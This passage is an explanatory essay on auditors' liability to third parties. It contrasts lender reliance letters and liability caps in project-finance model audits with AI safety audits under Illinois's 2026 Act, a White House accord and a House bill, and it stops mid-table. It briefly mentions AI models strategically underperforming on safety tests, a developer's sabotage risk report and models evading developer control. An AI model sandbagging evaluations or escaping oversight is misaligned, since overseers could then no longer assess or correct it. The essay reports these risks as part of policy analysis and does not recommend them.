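# Auditor liability to third parties and the design of assurance opinions on AI developers' safety claims

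## What an assurance opinion is and why it matters who may rely on it

An assurance opinion is a signed conclusion by an independent practitioner (commonly called an auditor) on whether a stated matter meets stated criteria. The familiar example is the auditor's report on a company's annual accounts, but practitioners also give opinions on greenhouse gas figures, compliance with a law, and whether a company's internal controls work. People who never hired the practitioner, called reliers, then act on the opinion. The law of auditor liability to third parties concerns what the practitioner owes reliers when the opinion is wrong.

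A bank that lends money to build a toll road expects to be repaid from the road's future income. The glossary of PPP Certification, a training scheme for public-private partnerships, accordingly ties a project's "bankability" to how sufficient and reliable its future cash flows are. A financial model, which is a spreadsheet of the project's costs, revenues and debt payments, forecasts those cash flows. According to Operis, a firm that audits such models, lenders insist on seeing the model and, at least in Europe, on an independent audit of it before they release any money. The auditor's job is to confirm that the model matches the project's contracts, not to judge whether the road is a good idea. Where the model and the contracts disagree, the parties now change the contracts at least as often as the model.

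Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI model and an insurer is deciding whether to cover it for doing so. The developer claims that its safeguards work. An outside auditor examines the claim and signs an opinion, then the hospital buys the model and the insurer writes the policy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider both kinds of audit reader: organisations that lack the expertise to evaluate an advanced AI system themselves, and insurers, some of whom currently exclude AI-related harm altogether. They add that an audit could help a buyer that is later sued show that it took reasonable care in adopting the system.

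The bank in the first case typically holds a reliance letter, in which the auditor accepts a duty to the bank, with liability capped at a fixed sum. Whether the hospital would hold anything comparable is mostly unsettled, because the 2026 laws and agreements that call for outside audits of AI developers largely leave open who may rely on those audits and who pays if they are wrong.

### What developers publish, and why outsiders cannot check it

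Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework contains the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A system card accompanies a new system and describes its behaviour, its risks and the tests behind those descriptions. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how much danger its models pose given the precautions in place. Anthropic has published one on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose.

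These documents may not address a particular reader's concerns. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with four categories of risk, and found that the policies fully covered only information security. They partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects such as emotional dependence. A hospital worried about false medical information, for example, is concerned with unintended behaviour, which the policies cover only in part.

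Checking the documents is harder still. As of December 2025, system cards often omitted details of method and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators, most of whom had only the access of an ordinary customer. A reader could not tell under what conditions a test had run, whether its result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company had softened or withheld a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues think that companies could and should publish more, but fuller disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Developers have good reason to withhold the details of how someone might misuse an AI model to build a weapon, and they run some systems only inside the company. A capable AI model may also strategically underperform on a test, and a reader could not detect this from the published score. The hospital therefore has to trust someone who has been inside the company, whereas the bank receives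 the spreadsheet itself and could pay anybody to recalculate it.

An outside assessor may not deserve the trust placed in it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

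### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have a general standard for opinions on matters other than past financial results, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets standards for the profession worldwide, and was not written with AI in mind. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects*, the board was still gathering information in October 2026 on how practitioners use the standard for other subjects, including "one-to-many reports" (one report for many recipients), and expected staff recommendations in December. "AI and cybersecurity assurance" was so far only on a list of new matters proposed for the board's catalogue of technology issues.

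Not all auditors of financial models follow ISAE 3000 either. Forvis Mazars' *Credible model audit for the AI era* argues that they should, and criticizes the wide variation in practice and documentation. The firm sells these audits, so it has a commercial interest in the higher standard. ISAE 3000's vocabulary still fits both cases.

| Element | Audit of a financial model | Opinion on an AI safety claim |
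|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The project company | The developer |
| Practitioner | The financial model auditor | The AI safety auditor |
| Intended users | The project company and its lenders | Perhaps customers, insurers, regulators, the public |
| Subject matter | The spreadsheet's calculations | The safeguards, and the developer's claim about them |
| Criteria | The project's contracts, and the rules of arithmetic, tax and accounting | A safety framework, a law or a technical standard |
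| Evidence | Recalculation, comparison with the contracts | Tests, internal records, staff interviews |
| Conclusion | Whether the financial model calculates correctly and matches the contracts | Whether the claim is fairly stated |

The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report. They do not always pay for it, because the company under examination or a legislature may engage the practitioner instead. Where a report will circulate widely, the IAASB allows the practitioner to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. Five banks in one loan fit that description, but a hospital, its insurer and a member of the public want different things from an AI safety opinion, and their common interest is much less clear.

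Subject matter can mean the thing being assessed or a statement someone makes about it. In an attestation engagement, the auditor checks a claim the developer has already made, while in a direct engagement the auditor assesses the safeguards from scratch and reports the outcome.

Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the matter. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. For a spreadsheet, the auditor can take most of the criteria from the contracts, but the word "safe" comes with no such criteria. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the matter, the practitioner can give an opinion on that aspect alone. An opinion that a customer takes to be about an AI model's safety may therefore cover only a single safeguard against a single misuse.

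More evidence may not make up for poor-quality evidence. Evidence is generally stronger when the practitioner obtains it directly or from outside the company, but even evidence that is sound in every detail can miss a fault. Operis' *Model audit* points out that checking a spreadsheet cell by cell will not necessarily reveal an error in the overall result, so the firm tests for the most common faults in two or three different ways. Brundage and colleagues likewise point out that an AI model may pass when examined on its own, while the risk comes from its interaction with other software, with hardware, or with the way the company makes decisions.

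An accountant who audits biological safeguards will need a biologist's help. The accountant must evaluate the biologist's competence and objectivity, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB's amended rules on outside experts (2026) apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence. The practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the developer's claim is fairly stated in all material respects. Errors are material if they are large enough to affect what readers decide. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that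 the claim is materially misstated.

The IAASB breaks the risk of a wrong conclusion into parts: the claim may be prone to error, the company's controls may fail to catch an error, and the practitioner's procedures may miss it. The practitioner directly controls only the last. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk, because auditors test selectively, use judgment, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

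Limited assurance covers a wide range. At the low end, it adds to readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential", and at the high end it stops just short of reasonable assurance. Practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify where in that range an engagement falls. Two limited assurance opinions with identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and anyone relying on one has to read the summary of procedures to find out how much work the practitioner did.

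Intended users need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences for them, and in some engagements only reasonable assurance will be meaningful. This seems true of claims about safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. But there may not be enough evidence to give reasonable assurance, and the IAASB does not accept that as a reason to switch to a limited assurance opinion. The practitioner must instead qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

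### Documents that resemble an opinion

Suppose a tester sends an AI model 500 dangerous requests and reports that it refused 498. This is a test result, and the reader must decide whether 498 is good enough and whether these were the right 500 requests. Accountants have a formal version of this kind of report, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and any appropriate third parties agree on the procedures and the practitioner reports factual findings without a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner chooses the procedures, may need to extend them when something unexpected turns up, and is responsible for the conclusion.

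A consultant's report gives advice, usually with recommendations, on a scope agreed with the client, and is generally for the client's benefit alone. A certificate, often in the form of a mark, records that a product or organisation has met a standard, and gives little or none of the reasoning. (Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may use a symbol only if a written report is readily available alongside it.) A rating places its subject on a scale so that readers can compare it with others. A credit rating, for instance, is a forecast that grades borrowers by how likely they are to repay. An assurance conclusion about a process, by contrast, ordinarily covers only the period examined and does not promise that the process will keep working.

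Titles don't reliably show which of these a reader has. Forvis Mazars notes that "model auditor" is an unregulated title. "Assurance", however, is a regulated term in many cases. In *A new frontier*, a November 2025 article in Journal of Accountancy, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware explains that her firm calls its product an "evaluation report" for that reason. The same article predicts that assurance over AI will resemble SOC reports, in which accountants evaluate the controls of companies that run systems for others. One of them, the SOC 3 report, is for general use, so anyone may read it, but permission to read it does not by itself give someone the right to sue over it.

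### What the auditor owes, and to whom

A developer that hires an auditor can sue for breach of contract if the auditor skimps on the work. A hospital that relies on the auditor's opinion but didn't sign the contract usually cannot, unless the contract gives it rights or the auditor makes it a separate promise.

Without a contract, the hospital's usual route is negligence. Details differ between countries, but broadly a claimant has to prove four things:

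- that the auditor owed it a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class;
- that the auditor fell below the standard of a competent practitioner;
- that this failure caused the claimant's loss;
- that the loss is of a kind for which the law gives damages.

An auditor who does everything a competent auditor would do and still misses a flaw has normally broken no duty, so an opinion can be wrong without being negligent.

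A claimant must show that relying on the opinion caused its loss, so a bank that would have made the same loan on the same terms without the audit cannot blame the audit. The kind of loss also matters. If a defective AI model injures a patient, courts readily recognise a duty to avoid causing that injury. If the hospital only has to scrap the system and write off what it paid, it has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Courts in many countries are wary of awarding damages for such loss in negligence. Nearly everything a lender can lose is pure economic loss, which largely explains why lenders want the auditor's promise in writing.

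ISAE 3000 does not settle who may rely on an assurance report. A practitioner may restrict a report to named users, but the lack of a restriction does not mean the practitioner owes a legal duty to everyone else. The IAASB writes that whether a duty exists depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction.

Auditors limit their exposure with two devices that are easy to confuse. A non-reliance notice is a statement that the auditor accepts no duty to a reader. A liability cap takes the duty for granted and limits what the auditor can be made to pay, usually in total to all reliers together. Suppose two lenders each lose $20 million through an auditor's carelessness. Under a $10 million cap they share $10 million. Under an effective non-reliance notice they get nothing, however careless the auditor was. (Some legal systems let courts strike down either device as unfair.)

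Liability compensates people who suffer losses because of a careless opinion, and it gives auditors a reason to take care. Brundage and colleagues focus on the second purpose when they list liability, alongside regulation and market pressure, as a way to hold AI auditors to high standards. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic statement of an old worry about liability, that an auditor liable to everyone who might read a report faces claims without limit in amount, time or number of claimants. Competent firms may then refuse the work. This would be a particular problem in AI safety, which has few auditors and where Brundage and colleagues want the number to grow quickly.

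A liability cap can make an auditor willing to give an opinion, but it can also weaken the auditor's incentive to test carefully. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor would earn $500,000 for an opinion, that the people relying on it stand to lose $200 million, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance the auditor carelessly misses a flaw and has to pay for the loss. The expected damages are $2 million, four times the fee, so a sensible firm declines. A $20 million cap reduces the expected damages to $200,000, and the firm accepts. But suppose another $150,000 of testing would halve the chance of a miss. Without the cap, that testing would save the auditor $1 million in expected damages, so it would be worth doing. With the cap, it would save only $100,000, so an auditor considering only its liability would skip it.

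## How lenders come to rely on a financial model audit

A bank lending to the toll road wants an auditor to check the spreadsheet, and it wants to be able to claim against the auditor if the check was careless. The auditor's client is often the project company and not the bank, so the bank's right to claim usually comes from a promise separate from the audit.

### Who appoints the auditor and who pays

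The borrower and the banks generally choose the auditor together. The *Template Project Finance Mandate Letter* (2020) from Infrastructure Asia, a Singapore government office that promotes infrastructure investment, has spaces for the lenders' advisers that both sides must agree on: lawyers, a technical adviser, an insurance adviser and a model auditor. To add anyone else, the banks need the project company's written approval of the adviser and the terms, including the fee. Banks that go ahead without approval pay the fee themselves, which implies that the company pays for the advisers it has approved.

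A lender can also hire auditors directly. The Scottish National Investment Bank, a public lender, has a standing arrangement for buying model audits, the *Due Diligence Framework Agreement Lot 2* (2024).

The choice of client affects what the auditor gets to see. In *Agreeing terms of engagement*, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) compares the possible clients for assurance work in general. It says that a company that hires an auditor to examine its own information must give the auditor access to its records and staff, disclose anything that could affect the conclusion, and confirm its statements in writing. If the users of the report are the client instead, the company has obligations only to them, and the auditor may need a separate contract to be sure of access. It is therefore convenient for the borrower to be the client, even though the banks care most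 about the auditor's conclusion.

### What the auditor checks

Operis cites a study by Raymond Panko in which 24% of spreadsheets built by MBA students with spreadsheet experience contained an error. A project's financial model is usually much more complicated than a student exercise. The firm sells two levels of check. In a high level review, its staff examine selected areas, check for common errors, review one corrected version and sign a letter of comfort. In a formal model audit, they examine the whole spreadsheet, review several corrected versions and sign a formal opinion letter. Only the formal audit leads to an agreed liability cap, and lenders typically require it before financial close, when the loan agreements are in place and the banks can begin to release money.

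An auditor can read the formulas cell by cell, or can rebuild the main calculations independently and compare the results. Operis analysts use the second method, reproducing the company's financial statements in their own spreadsheet and deliberately calculating them in a different way. Suppose two sheets in the company's model both deduct the road's maintenance costs. A cell-by-cell reading could miss the error, because each formula looks correct and different people may be checking the two sheets, but the rebuilt total will not match the company's.

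A rebuild can also miss a faulty formula that happens to give the right answer with the current inputs, according to BDO's *Financial Modelling & Assurance Services*, a brochure from a competing firm. If the formula for construction delays is wrong but the forecast assumes no delay, the rebuilt totals will agree with the company's, and the fault will show up only when someone enters a delay. BDO therefore reviews all the cells and also recalculates items that often go wrong, such as interest and inflation adjustments. It compares the totals with what the inputs imply and plots the main results over time to spot odd movements. Forvis Mazars' *Project Finance and Financial Modeling* describes a preference for rebuilding, with line-by-line checks where appropriate. These firms are all advertising, but the two objections are sound and are a good argument for using both methods.

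In a formal audit, Operis also matches every assumption in the spreadsheet to extracts from the project and loan contracts, and checks the accounting and tax treatment against the applicable standards and legislation. If the contract lets the toll rise with inflation every April and the spreadsheet raises it every January, the auditor reports a mismatch. Operis reviews the loan agreement's ratios and the lenders' sensitivity runs, which change an input such as inflation or an exchange rate to see whether the project could still repay. Because the auditor works from extracts, it could miss a mismatch with a clause that nobody supplied.

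The most important exclusion is whether the assumptions are realistic. The toll per car is in a contract, so the auditor can check it. The number of cars comes from a forecast, and the auditor checks only that the spreadsheet uses the forecast correctly. If the forecast is 30,000 cars a day and only 18,000 come, the banks can lose a great deal of money even though the spreadsheet contains no errors. The banks rely on other advisers and their own judgment for the traffic figure. (Accountants have a separate standard, ISAE 3400, for work on forecasts.) Operis writes in its marketing that lenders want assurance that a financial model is "fully representative of the real world", but none of the procedures it lists would establish how many people will drive on the road.

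Accountants have good reason to keep this exclusion. In *Reporting to Third Parties* (2021), Chartered Accountants Ireland tells its members to refuse to sign statements about a client's future solvency, because no amount of work could support them and the accountant would in effect become the client's guarantor. A lender that wants a guarantee should get it from a bank or buy insurance.

### Corrections, the final opinion and later changes

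The auditor reports errors and leaves the company to correct them, which keeps the auditor from having to check its own work. *The Operis approach to communicating issues and why it works* describes how the company's modeller sends the firm a version of the spreadsheet, receives a report of the issues, and sends back a new version, repeating this until no material errors remain.

Operis adds that the audit should never hold up the deal. This can conflict with finding errors, because an error found two days before financial close may force the parties to recalculate the loan when everyone involved, including the client, wants to sign.

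The final opinion covers one version of the file. A contract clause in Law Insider's online collection *Initial Financial Model Sample Clauses* ties the audit to the version in place on the day the project developer signs. The auditor must state that this version is free of mechanical errors and suitable for calculating compensation if the contract ends early. The spreadsheet therefore remains in use after the banks have made their decision, and an error in it can change what the parties owe each other years later. Chartered Accountants Ireland wants any reservations the auditor has in the body of the report, since a reader may never see the covering letter.

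An audit opinion no longer covers the file in use once someone changes the formulas. One contract in Law Insider's *Audit of Financial Model Sample Clauses* requires the developer to deliver a new audit opinion that the formulas reflect the contract within 30 days of certain changes. Another clause lets a public authority audit a revised model, at its own expense, before the payments it makes are adjusted.

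### How a bank gets the right to rely

A bank that merely receives a copy of the opinion has at best an uncertain claim in negligence. This arrangement is risky for the auditor too. ICAEW's *Managing the Professional Liability of Accountants* (2011, updated 2015) warns that accountants may owe a duty of care to an outsider, even one who pays them nothing, if they know when they take on the work that the outsider will want to rely on it. The accountants will also find it difficult to argue that the liability cap in the client's contract applies, because the outsider never signed that contract.

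An auditor who keeps quiet may therefore face more liability than one who accepts a duty in writing. This explains why auditors sign letters that expose them to claims from banks. Such a letter gives the bank a much firmer claim but limits how much it can recover from the auditor.

The most direct method is a three-party engagement, in which the company, the banks and the auditor all sign one contract. Chartered Accountants Ireland generally recommends this, and suggests that accountants consider taking legal advice before releasing a report to anyone who has not signed. One party can also sign for others. Grant Thornton's *Terms and Conditions* (2018) define the "addressees" as the client and anyone else on whose behalf the client signs and to whom the firm has agreed to accept a duty of care. A bank with this status is in a stronger position than one that is only named at the top of a report.

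A bank that is not party to the original contract can get a reliance letter, which ICAEW calls a "duty of care" letter. The letter covers work the auditor did for the company and may carry over the liability cap already agreed with the company. The bank must countersign it.

Some lenders arrive later, for instance by buying part of the loan. ICAEW's *Assurance Reports on Internal Controls of Service Organisations Made Available to Third Parties* (2006, replaced in 2020) describes a way to let latecomers rely on a report. The guidance concerned reports on companies that handle work such as pension administration for others, but the method also suits loans. The newcomer accepts the original engagement terms, including the limits on liability, as if it had signed them at the start. ICAEW notes that the original parties must consent. They have reason to be careful, because each newcomer may claim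 a share of the same capped sum.

A large loan can involve many banks, and collecting all their signatures is slow. In a loan clause from Law Insider's *Reliance and Rescission Sample Clauses*, every lender confirms that the arranger or agent (the banks that organise and administer the loan) may accept a reliance letter's terms on its behalf. The clause also covers letters the arranger or agent has already accepted. A lender can therefore be bound by a liability cap it had no part in negotiating.

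How hard an accountant should insist on signatures depends on what the third party could lose. Chartered Accountants Ireland's earlier *Reporting to Third Parties* (2002) contrasts a high-risk case, a body that compensates a client's customers if the client fails, with a low-risk one, a body that only does marketing for the client's industry. For a high-risk report, the third party must either join the contract or acknowledge in writing that the accountant owes it no duty, while for a low-risk report a notice in the report may be enough. A bank about to lend £200 million is plainly a high-risk case. ICAEW had taken a similar approach in 2001 in guidance called Audit 1/01, which Accountancy Age's *Accountants need accurate client information* (2001) presented as a response to growing demand from regulators and trade associations for reports on their members. ICAEW has since replaced Audit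 1/01, and the current version is *TECH 10/12 AAF (Revised) Reporting to Third Parties* (October 2024).

### The terms of reliance

The specimen liability cap from Chartered Accountants Ireland sets a single limit, including interest, on what the accountant must pay to the client, the third party and anyone else, whatever the legal basis of the claim. But the cap cannot protect an accountant from liability for its own fraud.

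A very low cap is risky for the auditor. Under English law, a cap on liability for negligence has to be reasonable. ICAEW warns that an unreasonable cap is unenforceable and that a court will not replace it with a fairer one, which leaves the auditor without the cap's protection. Factors that affect whether a cap is reasonable include the parties' bargaining power, whether the client could have hired someone else on better terms, and how much insurance the auditor could get. A court is more likely to uphold a cap that the parties negotiated.

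Operis offers liability caps of up to £20 million, but says the typical range is £5 million to £10 million. It describes its highest caps as among the largest in the market, and if that is right, many lenders are relying on audits with lower caps. Custom sets the limit in some other kinds of work. According to ICAEW's 2015 guidance, accountants who investigate companies for private equity deals widely set the cap using a formula that the six largest firms developed with the British Venture Capital Association in 1998. For reports on public transactions by listed companies, market participants expect no cap, following a 1995 agreement. The size of a cap seems to depend on bargaining and custom as well as on how much the reader could lose.

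Other terms can matter to a bank as much as the cap:

- The letter may set a time limit for claims. This is important for a 20-year loan, because an error in the formula for year 12 may do no visible harm until year 12.
- The bank may not pass the report on without the auditor's consent. ICAEW suggests that accountants may want to refuse if the new recipients are numerous or hard to define.
- The letter settles which country's law applies and which courts hear a dispute. It may also require the bank to claim against the firm and not against individual partners or staff.
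- The auditor may insist on paying only for its own share of the blame. If the company's modeller was equally at fault and cannot pay, the bank then bears that half of the loss.

A bank that accepts the client's terms also accepts the defences that the auditor could use against the client. In its 2006 guidance, ICAEW tells accountants to exclude liability for losses caused by fraud, misrepresentation or concealment by the company they examine. If the terms include that exclusion and the project company hides a side agreement that reduces its toll income, the bank could not recover from the auditor, even though the bank is the victim of the deception. However, ICAEW thinks an auditor probably could not reasonably exclude liability for bad information it was hired to check, but accepts that client fraud may be different.

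Finally, a lender can recover only what the auditor can pay. Forvis Mazars lists "occasional provider fragility" among the things that undermine trust in financial model audits. A small firm could sign a letter with a high liability cap but lack the assets or insurance to pay a claim of that size.

### Readers who may not rely

Some readers, such as an investor considering whether to buy the road, need to see the report but get no right to rely on it. The auditor can ask them to sign a release letter, or "hold harmless" letter. The reader acknowledges that the auditor did not prepare the report for them and owes them no duty, and agrees to bring no claim against the auditor and to keep the report confidential. Often the reader also promises to compensate the auditor if they break these terms.

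A signed release gives an auditor strong but not complete protection. ICAEW describes an auditor who knows the reader, considers the reader's interests during the work, and does not object when the reader says it wants to rely on the audit. A court might then treat the reader much like a client and enforce the release only if it is reasonable.

If the auditor cannot get a signature, it can put a non-reliance notice in the report. ICAEW's *Managing the professional liability of accountants illustrative wordings* includes a specimen, under which anyone other than the client relies on the report at their own risk. ICAEW says such a notice makes claims harder but does not rule them out. The auditor can weaken the notice by discussing the report with an outsider as if the notice did not exist.

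Another option is an indemnity, in which the client promises to reimburse the auditor for claims by outsiders. This is poor protection in project lending because banks are most likely to sue when the project has failed, and the project company may then have no money to reimburse the auditor.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct forecast for the toll road is £22 million a year of cash after running costs. An error in the spreadsheet raises this to £24 million, and the auditor carelessly misses it. The banks require a cover ratio of 1.20, so the yearly cash must be at least 1.2 times the yearly loan payment. They charge 6% interest, and the company repays the loan in equal annual payments over 20 years.

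At that rate, each £1 of yearly payment supports a loan of (1 − 1.06⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.06, or about £11.47. The banks lend as much as the cover ratio allows.

| | With the error | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | £24.0m | £22.0m |
| Largest yearly payment (cash ÷ 1.20) | £20.0m | £18.3m |
| Loan (payment × 11.47) | £229.4m | £210.3m |

The banks lend about £19.1 million too much, but they do not necessarily lose it. If the road earns the £22 million in the correct forecast, the company can still make its £20 million payments, but the cover ratio is 1.10, a thinner safety margin than the banks wanted.

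Now suppose traffic is poor and the road earns only £16 million a year, all of which goes to the banks. At 6%, that income is worth £183.5 million, so the banks lose £45.9 million of value on the loan they made. They would have lost £26.8 million on the smaller loan anyway. The difference is again £19.1 million, the most the error can add to their loss if they would otherwise have made the smaller loan. If the road earned £19 million a year instead, they would lose about £11.5 million on the larger loan and nothing on the smaller one.

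A £20 million cap would just cover the £19.1 million excess loan. If the error had inflated the yearly cash by £2.1 million instead of £2 million, the excess would have been slightly over £20 million. If the cap includes interest, one year's interest at 5% would also take a £19.1 million claim over it. Under a £10 million cap, the top of Operis' typical range, the banks would recover only about half of the excess. Five banks with equal shares would each receive £2 million of their £3.8 million share of the excess.

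The banks might claim the full £45.9 million, arguing that they would not have lent at all if they had known the true figures. A court would have to decide whether the auditor's duty extended to losses from poor traffic. Under the cap, the auditor would pay at most £20 million either way.

### The conditions that make this work

Project lending has several features that make it possible for an auditor to accept this liability, and an opinion on an AI developer's safety claims may lack some or all of them:

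- The reliers are few and named. The auditor can agree terms with each bank or its agent, and the banks can share one cap without each receiving a trivial amount. ICAEW's 2006 guidance accepts that a contract with every user of a report may be unachievable when there are many of them.
- They are experts with their own advisers. They know that the audit does not cover the traffic forecast, and they can negotiate the cap or refuse to lend, which also makes the cap easier to defend as reasonable.
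- They make one main decision, on a known date. The auditor knows before it signs what the banks will use the opinion for.
- The file is fixed. If someone changes a formula, everyone can see that the opinion no longer covers the version in use, and the contract may require a new audit.
- The answer is checkable. Two competent auditors with the same spreadsheet and contracts should agree on whether it calculates correctly, and years later an expert witness can open the same file and find the error. The bank must still prove that missing the error was careless, but there should be little dispute that it was an error.
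- The loan limits the loss. The banks cannot lose much more than the amount they lent plus interest, and the part that comes from a spreadsheet error is usually much smaller. The auditor and its insurer can estimate that amount before they agree to the cap.

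## The AI safety audits that laws and agreements call for

The toll road's banks get an audit because they refuse to lend without one, and they can agree with the auditor on who may rely on it and for how much. For most of the AI safety audits now planned, a legislature or the White House asks for the audit, the developer hires the auditor, and the report's eventual readers have no say in its terms. How useful the report is to them depends first on what the auditor had to examine and how much of the result the developer must publish.

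### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. A company counts as large if it has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets those thresholds, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

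The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. It requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a transparency report with each new AI model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI models. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have contributed to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from the audit about whether a model gives false medical information.

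The developer sets most of the criteria. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, applies mitigations and responds to incidents, but it lets the company choose the thresholds. A developer that promises in its framework to run 200 tests of its biological safeguards before each release and one that promises 5,000 can both get a clean report if they run the tests they promised.

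An auditor checking compliance with section 10, which bans misleading statements, might have to examine the developer's safety claims as well as its procedures. For example, if a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and the claim is materially false, the developer may have broken section 10. However, the Act excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor could find that the developer had complied even though its claim was wrong.

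The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's method, list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The Act does not define "internal controls", as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also does not specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not name any, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

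The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict notes and copies. If someone later sues, an auditor who could not copy anything may have few records and nothing like the toll road's spreadsheet for an expert witness to re-examine. Both sides would then depend on what the developer had kept. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act has no similar rule for evidence that never appeared in a published document.

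Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow.

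State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act provides for access "with redactions", and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests when officials hold them, so the legislature evidently expected officials to have them sometimes. A developer might hand them over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain them during a lawsuit. Until officials have the unredacted report, the attorney general may have to rely on the developer's redacted version when deciding whether to sue.

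The Act has no rule about who may rely on the audit. A violation does not give anyone a private right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A customer that loses money because of a careless audit therefore has no claim under the Act, but the Act preserves any rights and remedies the customer has under existing law. The Act doesn't forbid an auditor from printing a non-reliance notice on the published copy, and a cautious auditor probably would. DLA Piper leaves open whether the public reports will affect businesses that build products on the audited AI models.

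Under similar laws in California and New York, the public can read a developer's framework and transparency reports, but neither state requires an independent auditor to check whether the company did what it described. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as modelled substantially on those laws, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the significant addition. In late July 2026, DLA Piper found no other AI law in the United States that required such an audit.

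### The White House accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu described the terms more critically, writing that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

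The outside auditors are supposed to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. This is potentially a more useful question than the one in Illinois, because a company can follow every procedure in its framework and still have safeguards that fail. But according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, the criticism seems right. Without common standards, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and customers could mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

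The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

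The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract before knowing the criteria for the work. The audits also have no completion deadline, so the board committee could meet in January before receiving anything from the auditor. An auditor of a toll road's financial model, by contrast, would have draft contracts to compare with the spreadsheet and a financial close as a deadline.

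The December commitments identify only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report. They don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to a regulator. The contract between each developer and its auditor will therefore have to settle who else can see the report, whether anyone outside the company may rely on it, and the limit on the auditor's liability to those who do.

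This lack of rules allows something like the lenders' arrangement. A developer that does not have to publish its report could show it only to readers who sign the auditor's terms, and an insurer or a large customer could demand a reliance letter before doing business. The auditor would then know who was relying on its report. But the six companies have less than four weeks to hire auditors, and the outsiders who might want such letters are not part of those negotiations.

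### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create two kinds of report. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
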